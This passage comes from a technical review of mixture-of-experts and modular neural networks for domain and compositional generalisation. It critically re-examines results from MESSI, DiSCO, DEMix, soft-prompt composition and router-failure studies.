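Nguyen and colleagues also present an optimality theorem, but they claim only that a globally invariant representation "may" lose predictive information. The proof uses four domains and two features, each either 1 or −1. In domains 1 and 2, the feature X₁ equals the label and X₂ is random. In domains 3 and 4, X₂ equals the label and X₁ is random. One expert can keep X₁ for the first pair and another can keep X₂ for the second. According to the proof, a globally invariant representation must suppress at least one of these features.

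The example is less decisive than it seems. A single model can use the sum X₁ + X₂ as its representation. In all four domains, the sum is 2 or 0 equally often when the label is 1, and −2 or 0 equally often when the label is −1. The sum is therefore globally invariant, and a model that guesses when the sum is 0 is right 75% of the time. If the four domains are equally common, no router that receives only X₁ and X₂ can do better, because when the two disagree, their values don't indicate which one matches the label.

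If the input also contains a cue showing which pair of domains it comes from, a single network can output X₁ or X₂ as appropriate, as one network with a cue could follow both straight lines in the earlier example. This output equals the label in every domain, so it is also globally invariant and loses no accuracy.

Global invariance hurts performance when the available features predict the label better in some domains than in others, as with fur texture in photographs and paintings. The four-domain example doesn't cover that case.

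### How MESSI aligns its experts

MESSI adds six small experts with soft routing to DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The router receives the transformer's features, and a final classifier predicts the label from the experts' combined output. The alignment loss uses domain labels during training, but the router never receives them.

The alignment loss requires three calculations. For each expert m, domain i and class c, MESSI first computes the average router weight ρ_{i,c}^m. For each pair of domains, it then turns these averages into an alignment weight,

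a_{ijc}^m = σ(4ρ_{i,c}^m) · σ(4ρ_{j,c}^m),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, it multiplies each weight by the distance W between the expert's features for that class in the two domains, and adds up the results:

Σ_m Σ_c Σ_{i<j} a_{ijc}^m · W(Z_{i,c}^m, Z_{j,c}^m).

The distance comes from optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another so that matched points are as close as possible overall. Suppose an expert's feature has the values 1 and 3 for two photographs of dogs and 2 and 6 for two cartoons of dogs. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 6 gives an average squared distance of 5, and the other pairing gives 13, so the distance is 5. MESSI uses a smoothed version in which a point can be partly matched to several others.

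MESSI reduces the alignment of irrelevant pairs but never removes it entirely. An expert that handles all dogs in both domains gets an alignment weight of 0.96 for dogs, while one that handles none of them still gets 0.25, because σ(0) is 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues also stop the alignment loss from changing the router through these weights. The router learns from the classification error and two routing terms, and gets no direct signal about which domains share a rule.

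One routing term penalises uncertainty about which expert to use for an image:

−Σ_m π_m(x) log π_m(x),

where π_m(x) is the router's weight for expert m. This is 0 if one expert gets all the weight and 1.79 if six experts get equal weights. The other routing term discourages uneven use across the dataset by adding up the squared differences between each expert's average weight and 1/6. A separate diversity term penalises correlations between the outputs of different experts.

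### Accuracy and cost

MESSI had the highest average accuracy of the models compared on the small transformer:

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE, figures from Nguyen and colleagues | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| GMoE, figures from Li and colleagues | 88.1 | 74.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 64.9 |
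| MESSI | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

MESSI leads GMoE by 2.0 points with the lower GMoE figures and by 1.3 with the higher ones, which also put GMoE level with MESSI on DomainNet. The plain-training row exactly matches the results Li and colleagues reported for their own transformer, so it may not come from a new run under MESSI's settings.

On PACS, MESSI's advantage over GMoE came mostly from sketches (7.4 points) and cartoons (5.0 points), with only 0.2 points on photographs. PACS has only three training domains at a time, so a subset that leaves any out can contain at most two.

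A dataset of wildlife pictures from 243 training cameras is a better test, because the idea concerns many partly similar domains. On unseen cameras, MESSI scored 33.2 and GMoE 26.7 on macro F1, which counts every species equally. MESSI also led by 3.9 points on new pictures from the training cameras, so more than half of its 6.5-point lead on unseen cameras may come from being a better classifier in general.

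With the alignment, training MESSI on PACS took 12.39 times as long as plain training of ResNet-50 and about six times as long as training GMoE. A faster version of MESSI, which compares the groups of features without solving a matching problem, took 4.24 times as long as plain training. Its average accuracy was 64.3%, only 0.1 points above GMoE in the same comparison. Neither version needs the alignment calculation after training, and MESSI made predictions slightly faster than GMoE.

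### What the ablation implies

To find the source of the gain, Nguyen and colleagues tested reduced versions of MESSI on PACS. Experts without alignment or the other added terms scored 89.1%, which is above the paper's figure for GMoE and accounts for 2.9 points of MESSI's 4.7-point gain over plain training. Aligning all pairs of domains gave 87.1%, selective alignment without the routing terms gave 89.0%, and the full model reached 90.9%.

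These results seem to show that global alignment does damage and selective alignment avoids it. However, the globally aligned version also includes the routing and diversity terms, while the 89.1% version has none of them. It is fairer to compare versions with the same terms:

| Alignment | Without routing and diversity terms | With routing and diversity terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 86.9 |
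| All pairs of domains | Not reported | 87.1 |
| Pairs weighted by the router | 88.6 | 90.9 |

When the other terms are present, global alignment changes accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that global alignment discards useful features. Selective alignment adds 4.0 points with these terms but nothing without them, and the terms lower accuracy when used without alignment.

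One possible explanation is that the parts depend on each other. Alignment within a subset makes sense only if the router assigns images clearly, and an expert that receives fewer kinds of image may need alignment to avoid learning their peculiarities. Another is that the settings favour the full model over the reduced versions. On one PACS split, an alignment weight of 0.01, the value used in the final model, raised target accuracy from 89.2% to 91.7%. Weights ten times smaller and ten times larger both gave 89.2%.

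A control with randomly selected pairs scored 87.0%, which suggests that it matters where the model applies alignment. But by the researchers' measure, the control's alignment pattern was almost the same as the global version's, so it adds little independent evidence.

The routing figures raise a more serious doubt. In the full model, the six experts' average weights had a standard deviation of 0.36 on PACS. This would be 0 if all the experts had equal weight, and about 0.37 or 0.41, depending on the formula, if one expert received all the weight. If the reported figure is right, one expert typically received about 90% of the weight or more, despite the balancing term.

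An expert that serves every domain gets a high alignment weight for every pair, so it is close to a single globally invariant model. MESSI does better on unseen domains than the invariant models it was compared with, but these figures make it doubtful that separate invariances explain its advantage on PACS. On OfficeHome the experts may share the work more evenly, although 38% of them still received almost no weight. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned subsets may not correspond to meaningful groups of domains.

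### Different causes within one domain

Domain labels are of limited use if examples from the same domain follow different rules. Sun, Hassan and colleagues study this problem for graphs in *Diverse and Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Causal Subgraph–Based Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (2026). A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Two molecules may have the same biological effect because of different parts of their structure, and a method that looks for one invariant part in all molecules would miss this.

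In DiSCO, each expert selects some of a graph's edges and predicts the label from the part that remains. A penalty discourages the experts from selecting the same edges. During training, the router learns to favour the experts with the lowest error on each graph. It chooses based on statistics such as each expert's confidence, and the method needs no domain labels.

Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in a new domain, which is the sum of three parts:

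- the error of the best possible predictor for that domain,
- the amount by which the most suitable expert falls short of that predictor,
- the average of (1 − π*) · Γ, where π* is the router's weight for the most suitable expert and Γ is how much greater the worst other expert's error is.

If the suitable expert gets a weight of 0.9 and Γ is 2, the last part is 0.2. The formula usefully separates the quality of the experts from the quality of the routing. But it assumes that at least one expert will suit each new domain, which making the experts different doesn't guarantee. It also assumes that one expert will suit the whole domain, although DiSCO's premise is that graphs within a domain may need different experts.

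DiSCO averaged 75.3 on six tests from GOOD, a benchmark for graphs under changed conditions. Plain training averaged 64.2 and IRM 64.5. The best rival, LECI, averaged 73.5 and needed domain labels. But DiSCO came fourth on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds, or core structures.

DiSCO averaged 70.8 with one expert, 74.7 with four and 75.3 with eight. The eight-expert version gained 11.1 points over plain training. The single-expert design, which includes selecting part of the graph, accounts for 6.6 of those points, and the additional experts account for 4.5. Part of that 4.5 may come from the larger model, since computation grows in proportion to the number of experts.

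But extra capacity is not the whole explanation. Without the diversity penalty, the average for eight experts fell to 72.4. On the molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds, they scored 66.0, below the 67.1 for one expert. This is clearer evidence for dividing the work among experts than MESSI's results on PACS, because it compares the same method with one expert and with several.

### A shared expert beside the specialised ones

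When experts are fully separate, each must learn for itself whatever all the domains have in common. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore combine specialised experts with a shared one. Their task is to plan short delivery tours for vehicles with limited capacity. The output of each mixture layer is

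E_shared(x) + Σ_j g_j(x) E_j(x),

where the sum covers the three specialised experts, out of eight, with the highest router scores. The shared expert runs on every input.

The training problems had customers spread uniformly, grouped in clusters or arranged in a mixture of both. The tests included four other spatial patterns. In the part of the model that builds the tour, the router selects experts once per problem, using a summary of the customers' locations. An additional task trains the model to produce summaries that distinguish the three training patterns.

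Miao and colleagues measured how much longer the tours were than those from LKH-3, a conventional solver. AMDKD is a single model that learned from several teachers, each trained on one pattern. POMO, the design on which the new model builds, trained only on uniform problems. With 100 customers and limited vehicle capacity, the results on three of the unseen patterns were as follows:

| Unseen pattern | Shared and specialised experts | AMDKD | POMO |
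|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 1.06% | 1.36% | 1.34% |
| Explosion | 0.92% | 1.23% | 1.06% |
| Grid | 0.86% | 0.98% | 0.89% |

The mixture did best on all three, although it took about twice as long as the other models. POMO came close on the grid, so the grid pattern seems to be a mild change for a model trained on uniform problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared expert, because the new model also differs in expert design and training schedule.

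Miao and colleagues intend the shared expert to learn what stays the same across patterns, but the formula doesn't enforce this. The weights of the selected experts add up to 1, so adding any function to the shared expert and subtracting it from every specialised expert leaves the output unchanged. For example, a shared output of 10 with specialised outputs of −3 gives the same total as a shared output of 7 with specialised outputs of 0. Tour accuracy therefore cannot determine which knowledge belongs in the shared expert. To make that expert invariant, training would need another constraint, such as an alignment penalty on its features alone.

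## Do parts trained separately work when combined in new ways?

Researchers can test recombination directly by training a model on each part alone and then presenting several parts at once, which DomainBed does not do. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, using image corruptions, which a program can apply on top of one another.

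### One corruption in training, several in the test

The six corruptions were a change of contrast, blur, random specks of noise, inversion, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. Each training image had one corruption or none, which made seven training conditions. Each test image had between two and six corruptions. There are 1,950 such combinations if order counts, and the test covered 160 of them, including all 30 ordered pairs. Mason and colleagues ran the test on handwritten characters (EMNIST), ten classes of object (CIFAR-10) and the faces of 388 people (FaceScrub).

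They compared three methods:

- **Plain training** fits one network to all seven conditions.
- **Contrastive training** also fits one network, but adds a loss that encourages it to represent an image in the same way whatever the corruption.
- **Modular training** fits a network to clean images, freezes it and then trains one module per corruption. Each module sits between two layers of the frozen network and learns to turn the representation of a corrupted image into that of the clean original.

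If z and z′ represent the same image under two different corruptions, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity, the z_k represent other images and τ is 0.15. The loss falls when the two versions of the image become more alike, or when they become less like other images. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9 and the only other image has a similarity of 0.3, the loss is (0.3 − 0.9)/0.15 = −4.

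All three methods came close to the best possible accuracy on single corruptions. Their accuracy fell as the number of corruptions grew, and the two single networks rarely did better than guessing on five or six. Contrastive training improved only slightly on plain training. The modules had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where contrastive training was marginally ahead.

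The single networks composed to some extent. They had never seen two corruptions together, but they scored far above chance on pairs and fairly well on triples.

### What the modules had in their favour

Mason and colleagues gave the modular network a list of the corruptions in each test image so that it could run the right modules, which is called oracle routing. They gave the single networks only the image, and did not test one that also received the list. The comparison therefore shows that the modules can work together when somebody selects them correctly, but not that a router could select them from the image alone.

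Modular and contrastive training also need paired data, meaning the same picture with and without a corruption. A program can easily produce such pairs, but a photographer can't take the same street in fog and in sunshine with every car in the same place.

The order in which the modules run can matter too. Suppose one corruption halves a pixel's brightness x and another then inverts it to 1 − x. A pixel of brightness 0.8 becomes 0.4 after the halving and 0.6 after the inversion. Undoing the inversion first gives 0.4 and then the original 0.8, but undoing the halving first gives 1.2 and then −0.2, which isn't a possible brightness. In the modular network, modules in earlier layers always run first, so two modules in different layers run in the same order whichever corruption came first.

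Mason and colleagues also tried modules that repair the image one after another before passing it to a classifier. These did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions, largely because the order of the modules affected the results. But with more corruptions they often did better than all the other methods, so the main modular design is probably not the best.

The results also depended heavily on chance. The researchers ran each experiment from three random starting points and reported the run they considered most instructive. In another run, the modules did better on CIFAR-10 images with five corruptions but much worse on FaceScrub, mainly because of where in the network each module was placed. The researchers chose each position by briefly training a module at every possible point and keeping the one with the best accuracy on its own corruption. Position had little effect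 on that accuracy but a large effect on combinations, so the researchers could not reliably choose positions using the training conditions.

### Does invariance predict success on combinations?

Mason and colleagues measured how similarly each neuron near the network's output responded to the training corruptions. On EMNIST, this invariance score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations of corruptions. In some results, a modular network was less invariant than the single networks but more accurate than either was on any combination.

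A different score, which measured how similarly a neuron responded to a combination and to the closest single corruption in it, did predict accuracy. But networks with more invariance among the training corruptions did not consistently score higher on it. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, though on CIFAR-10 the first score correlated with accuracy for plain training.

This is evidence against relying on invariance across the training conditions, but it is limited in two ways. Contrastive training raised invariance only slightly, so the experiment doesn't show how a strongly invariant network would perform. The modules also learned with a contrastive loss, which pulled each corrupted image towards its clean version. The modular method therefore encouraged invariance too, but to one corruption at a time, with separate parameters for each.

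### Separate encoders for separate attributes

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models across six datasets to recognise attributes such as size, shape and colour. They tested the models on new combinations of these attributes, and varied how far those combinations were from the ones in training.

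Suppose the training images include small red cubes, small blue balls and large blue cubes, but no small blue cubes. A model has then seen every pair of a small blue cube's attributes, so it can succeed even if it treats "small cube" as a single unit. A harder test also removes the pairs, leaving no small cubes, blue cubes or small blue objects in training. To succeed, the model must have learned the three attributes separately. On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect on the easier test but struggled on the harder one.

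Models with an entirely separate network for each attribute clearly did better on the harder version than any single network, including ConvNeXt, the strongest single design. However, they need a full set of parameters for every attribute. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose Attribute Invariant Networks, which compute the prediction for attribute i as

f_i(x) = g_i(m(h_i(x))).

Each attribute has its own encoder h_i and final classifier g_i, and all attributes share the large middle part m. In the experiments, each encoder was only the first layer of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. During training, an error in predicting colour changes the colour encoder and the shared part, but not the shape encoder.

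The paper reports a "23.43% accuracy improvement", which is the average gain over a plain ResNet-18 on unseen combinations. This figure must be in percentage points, because the gains on the four datasets below average 26.7 points, while the relative increases range from 29% to 486%.

| Model | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 41.6 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
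| Attribute Invariant Network | 6.4–16% | 54.0 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| Separate network per attribute | 300–600% | 70.8 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

The Attribute Invariant Network gets about four-fifths of the gain that fully separate networks get on these datasets. The stated reduction in overhead from 600% to 16% applies to parameters, not computation, because the shared part must still run once for each attribute.

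These experiments test new combinations, but the parts train together and need a label for every attribute. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that their method encourages independence between attributes but doesn't ensure it, so an encoder can still learn shortcuts from attributes that correlate in training.

### When the task comes already divided

Experts are easiest to recombine when each can work on its own piece of the input. In *Task-Agnostic Experts Composition for Continual Learning*, Quarantiello, Cossu and Lomonaco (2025) trained seven image classifiers separately, each on three kinds of object and a category for everything else. Every test image was a two-by-two grid with an object in two of its squares. The system cut the image into squares, ran every expert on each square and took the most confident answer.

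It identified both objects in 58% of images, although none of the experts had seen a pair. The best alternative scored 26%. But the alternatives had to learn each of 100 pairs as a separate label, spread over a sequence of tasks, so their low scores partly reflect forgetting.

If errors on the two objects are independent, 58% corresponds to about 76% per object, compared with the 88% the experts averaged on their own test images. Part of this difference may arise because the system compares the confidence of seven separately trained experts, and nothing in their training puts their scores on a common scale. The system also receives the squares ready-made, so the experts never have to deal with objects that overlap or affect each other's appearance.

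### Why separately trained experts may not fit together

Mason and colleagues' modules all plug into the same frozen network, so they share a definition of what a clean image should look like inside that network. Experts trained entirely separately have no such shared reference. Morshed and Boddeti (2026) study how this affects models that generate images or robot movements when each model trains on a different dataset and the owners cannot share their data (*Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data*).

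Such a model starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a finished image. Its velocity field v(x) gives the direction of the next step from the point x, and v(x, y_i) gives the direction for an image with attribute y_i. To generate a combination of attributes, one can add up their separate effects:

v(x) + Σ_i [v(x, y_i) − v(x)].

For two attributes, this equals v(x, y_1) + v(x, y_2) − v(x). The formula is valid only if the attributes are independent given x.

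A simplified version of Morshed and Boddeti's illustration, using average positions instead of velocities, shows how combining separately trained experts can fail. The data lie at the four corners of a square, where x and y are each −1 or 1. Expert A trains on the two left corners and expert B on the two bottom corners, so neither sees the top right corner at (1, 1).

A's average for "top" is (−1, 1) and B's average for "right" is (1, −1), which add up to (0, 0). The formula then subtracts an overall average. Subtracting A's overall average, (−1, 0), gives (1, 0), and subtracting B's, (0, −1), gives (0, 1). Neither result is the missing corner.

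Part of the problem is a spurious correlation. A was trained on "top" only on the left, so its average for "top" includes being on the left. Pooling the data doesn't remove this correlation. A single model trained equally on all three corners has an overall average of (−1/3, −1/3), so the formula gives (1/3, 1/3). The other part is that the experts are incompatible, so the answer depends on which of them supplies the overall average.

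Making the attributes independent within each expert is not enough. If one dataset contains only red fours and another only blue sevens, colour and digit can't be correlated within either dataset, because neither attribute varies. But colour predicts the digit perfectly when the two datasets are combined.

Morshed and Boddeti therefore add a second stage of training. The owners first exchange models but not data. Each expert then continues training with a penalty on the difference between its own velocity for a full combination and the sum of the separate effects, some of which come from the other experts. In another version, a single new network learns from examples the experts generate, with a similar penalty.

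One of their tests uses recordings of a robot arm that moves a cube between the four quarters of a surface. The recordings contain no diagonal moves, so the robot must combine a familiar start with a familiar destination. The following success rates are for two experts trained on different kinds of move:

| Method | Known moves | New diagonal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated averaging of the two models' parameters | 27.7% | 9.0% |
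| Separate experts with a simple router | 67.7% | 29.7% |
| Separate experts weighted by estimated data density | 68.7% | 18.3% |
| Experts with the second stage of training | 68.3% | 53.0% |
| Single network trained from the experts | 65.7% | 54.7% |

The separate experts in the second and third rows already had the independence penalty within each dataset. They did as well on known moves as the experts with the second stage, so their accuracy there could not have predicted their failure on diagonal moves. The single network did about as well on new moves as the experts it learned from. In this test, success on new moves depended on making the experts' knowledge compatible, and keeping the experts separate afterwards made little difference.

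The method also needs enough variety across the whole dataset. Every attribute value must occur at least once, and the data must contain at least 1 + Σ(n_i − 1) different combinations, where n_i is the number of values of attribute i. Four starts and four destinations require at least 7 of the 16 combinations, and the recordings contained 12. Ten digits and ten colours require at least 19 of 100. Morshed and Boddeti's experiment with coloured digits included 50, and there too the second stage produced much better images of unseen combinations.

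### Why training together can leave nothing to recombine

Training the parts together avoids incompatible experts, but the parts may then fail to become different. Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Different*, found this in diffusion policies, which control a robot by starting from a random movement and removing the noise in steps. In their version, several components each predict the noise, a router computes a weighted sum of the predictions, and training corrects only that sum.

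On two sets of simulated tasks, the four components became near-copies of one another, so selecting a different combination of them would change very little. Their predictions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, and together they contributed only about 1.1 independent directions out of a possible four.

Laprevotte and colleagues add a penalty for overlap between components. They take the absolute value of each number in component i's prediction and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector q_i. The penalty for components i and j is (q_i · q_j)². For predictions of (5, 0) and (0, 5), the penalty is 0. Predictions of (3, 4) and (4, −3) are also perpendicular, but their penalty is 0.96² ≈ 0.92 because both components act strongly on both coordinates. The penalty therefore favours divisions in which each component controls its own coordinates.

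In a simple navigation task on a plane, this division allowed new combinations. One component learned horizontal movement and the other vertical. With a suitable penalty, a single component solved problems along one axis 97% of the time, compared with 16% without it. Training covered only two dimensions, but applying a component along each axis of a three-dimensional space raised success there from 0% to 99%. However, the task suits the penalty unusually well because movement along one axis doesn't affect movement along another. Laprevotte and colleagues note that separately trained one-dimensional components could also have solved the task.

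The robot experiments measure success on the kinds of tasks the models trained on, so they do not test recombination. The best penalty raised average success from 17.8% to 23.2% on one set of kitchen tasks, but success fell from 56.1% to 55.3% on a simpler set. In further tests, the strongest penalty usually reduced success even though it made the components more distinct, because accurate control sometimes requires several components to act on the same coordinate. The researchers warn that less overlap doesn't guarantee that components will work in unseen combinations.

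### Language models with one expert per domain

In some language models, the designers assign one expert to each domain of text. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight domains, including news, court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. They replaced every feed-forward block with eight experts, one per domain. During training, each document's domain label selects the expert, so the model needs neither a learned router nor load balancing.

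The experts are not completely separate, because all domains share and train the rest of the model, including the attention layers. These shared layers give the experts a common format for their inputs and outputs. Gururangan and colleagues also tried alternating the expert blocks with shared ones, but this did worse in preliminary experiments, especially in domains whose vocabulary differed most from the others.

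The table gives perplexity averaged over the eight training domains. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. Model size is the number of parameters held on each processor, and all models of the same size had the same training time.

| Model | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
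|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, equal data from each domain | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| The same, with a token that names the domain | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, expert chosen by the true label | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, weighted mixture of experts | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

At the smallest size, DEMix clearly outperformed even the single model that also received the domain label. At the largest size, mixing the experts only matched that single model, although DEMix had 7 billion parameters in total and the single model had 1.3 billion. Oracle routing, which uses only the expert with the correct label, did slightly worse than the single model at this size. Mixing the experts was always better than oracle routing, which suggests that text from one source can benefit from what the model learned from others.

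These results are for known domains, so they measure ordinary accuracy rather than recombination. Gururangan and colleagues also tested their model on eight new domains, including tweets, commercial contracts, restaurant reviews and computer code. They report that a weighted mixture of experts generalised better to these domains, and that relying on a single expert could hurt performance. But a new domain is not necessarily a new combination of known parts. A contract may draw on the vocabulary of court opinions and news, while computer code may follow rules that appeared in none of the training domains.

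DEMix also lets users add an expert for a new domain without changing the existing experts, so the model doesn't forget the old domains. This tests retention, but it doesn't show whether the old and new experts can together solve a problem that neither can solve alone.

### Combining experts as prompts

A more recent approach leaves the model's parameters unchanged and stores each expert in the model's input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, start with four versions of the same language model, each trained with reinforcement learning in one domain: mathematics, code, science or following instructions. For each expert, they train a soft prompt, a series of 256 vectors that the original model reads before a question. The vectors don't have to correspond to words. Training adjusts them until the original model gives answers like the expert's.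 To combine experts, a user places their prompts one after another.

The researchers tested each domain with one benchmark:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.94 | 58.61 | 44.38 | 42.71 | 50.41 |
| Separate full experts, each on its own domain | 81.77 | 66.92 | 50.44 | 67.33 | 66.61 |
| Separate prompts, each on its own domain | 80.89 | 64.67 | 49.24 | 66.71 | 65.38 |
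| All four prompts together | 80.47 | 64.67 | 57.77 | 68.42 | 67.83 |

The four prompts together scored higher than the separate experts under oracle routing, 67.83 against 66.61. The whole advantage comes from the science benchmark, where the prompts scored 7.33 points higher. On the other three benchmarks, they averaged 0.8 points lower than the experts. Most of the science gain seems to come from the mathematics prompt, because removing it lowered the science score by 6.54 points.

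This transfer is the closest the experiment comes to composition, since some science questions probably need both scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. But each benchmark covers a domain that one of the experts was already trained on, and none isolates questions that require two skills at once. The average therefore mainly shows that the model retains four skills when all the prompts are present. The effect is not specific to prompts, since a standard method that merges the four experts' parameters averaged 67.47 and also scored 57.07 in science.

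To prepare the prompts to work together, Zhang and colleagues placed unrelated text before the prompt in half of the training examples, so that each prompt would learn to work regardless of the text before it. Without this step, the four prompts combined averaged 64.50, less than the separate prompts. With it, reversing their order made little difference, and the average was 67.72.

Training each new prompt with the earlier prompts it would later be combined with was less successful. The earlier prompts stayed fixed, and the final average was 65.17. This fits the earlier results of Bahdanau and colleagues, whose modules came to depend on the other modules they were trained with. Training a part in varied contexts seems to prepare it for reuse better than training it with one fixed set of other parts, although Zhang and colleagues tested this with only one model and four domains.

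The prompts still interfered with each other somewhat. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction score from 66.71 to 64.58, and removing the mathematics prompt from the full set raised the code score by 1.87 points. On six benchmarks outside the four domains, including financial reasoning and the use of software tools, the combined prompts averaged 56.6, compared with 50.3 for the original model and 54.1 for the merged experts. These benchmarks test more than retention, but they don't specify which known skills each question combines, so a model could improve on them through better general reasoning without combining the four experts in new ways.

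## Does the router still choose the right expert when conditions change?

Mason and colleagues specified which modules their network ran on each image. Most systems instead use a router trained on the same data as the experts, so under new conditions the router may choose badly even if every expert still works.

Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Attention for Compositional Modularity*, found this pattern in a simple arithmetic task. Most of their networks did poorly on new combinations of operations when the router chose the modules, but did well when the researchers scored them using the best possible choice of modules.

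### Good modules, wrong choices

Each problem consists of two numbers between −1 and 1 and two operations. The model has to apply the first operation to the two numbers, then the second operation to the result and the first number. With 0.1, 0.04, addition and multiplication, the steps are 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14 and 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.014. With ten operations there are 100 ordered pairs, and the researchers kept ten of these out of training for the test.

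The network has 30 small modules and runs one at each of two steps. The training signal depends only on the final answer, so nothing tells the network how to divide the problem. To select a module, the router compares the problem with a trainable vector for each module. Ostapenko and colleagues tried several ways of doing this:

- **Cross-attention** compares each part of the problem separately with each module and picks the module with the highest score.
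- **Concatenation** joins all the parts into one long vector and compares that with the modules.
- **A transformer encoder** first summarises the whole problem in a shorter vector.
- **The structural oracle** looks only at the first operation in the first step and only at the second operation in the second step. It still has to learn which module suits each operation.

Only the structural oracle reliably specialised and did well on new pairs. Cross-attention came second. All the modular networks had a lower error on new pairs than a single large network, so the modular design helped even when expert selection was imperfect.

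Two further tests suggest that the router is the main problem. In one, the researchers replaced the modules with hard-coded versions of the correct operations and trained only the selection of modules. Even then, only the structural oracle specialised perfectly. In the other, they kept the trained modules, tried all 30² = 900 possible paths through the network and reported the lowest loss. These losses fit on a plot whose axis ends at 0.02, whereas the axis for the routers' own choices runs to 0.7.

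The best-path test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers needed the correct answers to find the best path. If they picked one path for each pair of operations, it had to fit many examples, which is unlikely to happen by luck. But if they picked a path separately for each example, luck could explain much of the result. The closest of 900 random guesses spread evenly between −1 and 1 is typically only about 0.001 from the target. The test with hard-coded modules doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that selection can fail on its own.

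The researchers also found that the transformer encoder router based its choices on the two numbers as well as the operations, although the numbers have no bearing on which module is needed. In one run with ten operations, it scored about 0.25 for specialisation, where 1 means that each operation always goes to the same module. A run with cross-attention scored about 0.92, and neither run had collapsed.

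Restricting the router's input to one part of the problem at a time made the transformer encoder specialise considerably better. More training data improved specialisation for cross-attention and the structural oracle, but reduced it for the routers that mixed all the parts together.

### Cues that only accompany a regime

The numbers in that task were random, so they carried no information about the operation. In real data, irrelevant details often accompany a regime, so a router can rely on them without making any errors in training.

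Suppose that a cue c identifies the regime and another cue s merely accompanies it. Throughout training, both are 1 in regime A and −1 in regime B. A linear router prefers expert A by the score difference

ac + bs.

Because c and s are always equal in training, only the sum a + b matters. A router with a = 3 and b = 1 and a router with a = 1 and b = 3 both give expert A a weight of 0.98 on inputs from regime A. If s then changes sign, the difference for these inputs becomes a − b. The first router still gives expert A a weight of 0.88, but the second gives it only 0.12. Gradient descent that starts with a = b = 0 raises both equally, so after the sign change the difference is zero and the router gives each expert a weight of 0.5.

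*Beyond Routing* (2026) reports such a case in image models. The experts seemed to specialise in categories such as birds or planes, judging by the images the router sent them. Tests on a second image collection showed that some were responding to low-level image properties instead. A familiar object with different low-level properties could therefore be sent to a different expert.

Routers in language models seem to combine many cues. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing less accurately when they used fewer of the features active in a token. A router that combines many cues may still choose the right expert when any one of them changes, but it is harder to predict which changes will make it choose the wrong one.

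Sometimes the current token doesn't indicate which expert the router should choose. In *Affinity Is Not Enough*, Wong (2026) ran a small experiment with four experts, testing a router at points where the next token came from a new domain. The router gave the correct expert a weight of only 0.006, because the current token still belonged to the old domain. A version with a memory of earlier tokens, a record of each expert's recent errors and a prediction of the next state gave the correct expert a weight of 0.748. This can work only if the earlier tokens hint at when the domain will change, which real text may not provide.

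### Wrong routes in language models

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, looked for better routes in trained language models. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they replaced the router's choice of 8 experts in the last mixture layer with each of 32 alternative sets of 8, drawn at random from the highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probability of the solution's next token under all 33 routes, including the router's own.

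For 79% of tokens, the choice of route hardly mattered because nearly every route gave the right token a very high probability. The choice mattered more for the 7% of tokens to which the alternative routes gave an average probability of at most 50%. For these tokens, the router's route gave the right token a probability of 40.2%, while the best route gave it 60.6%. The router's route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice.

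These figures make the router look worse than it is, because almost any route looks poor beside the best of 33 selected using the correct answer. The router's route was among the ten best 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance, so on these tokens it was about as good as a typical alternative and seldom outstanding. Stronger evidence that routing matters comes from Yoon and colleagues, who retrained only the last router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. This changed how often the model solved competition problems within a given number of attempts.

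One proposed explanation for poor routing is the way top-k routers learn. When a token goes to 8 of 128 experts, the model computes the error only for that route. The scores of the other 120 experts get no training signal from the token, so training never tests whether another route would have been better. Load balancing doesn't provide that signal.

The study concerns hard tokens in text the model wrote itself, so it doesn't test new conditions. If anything, it suggests that routers can be unreliable even before conditions change.

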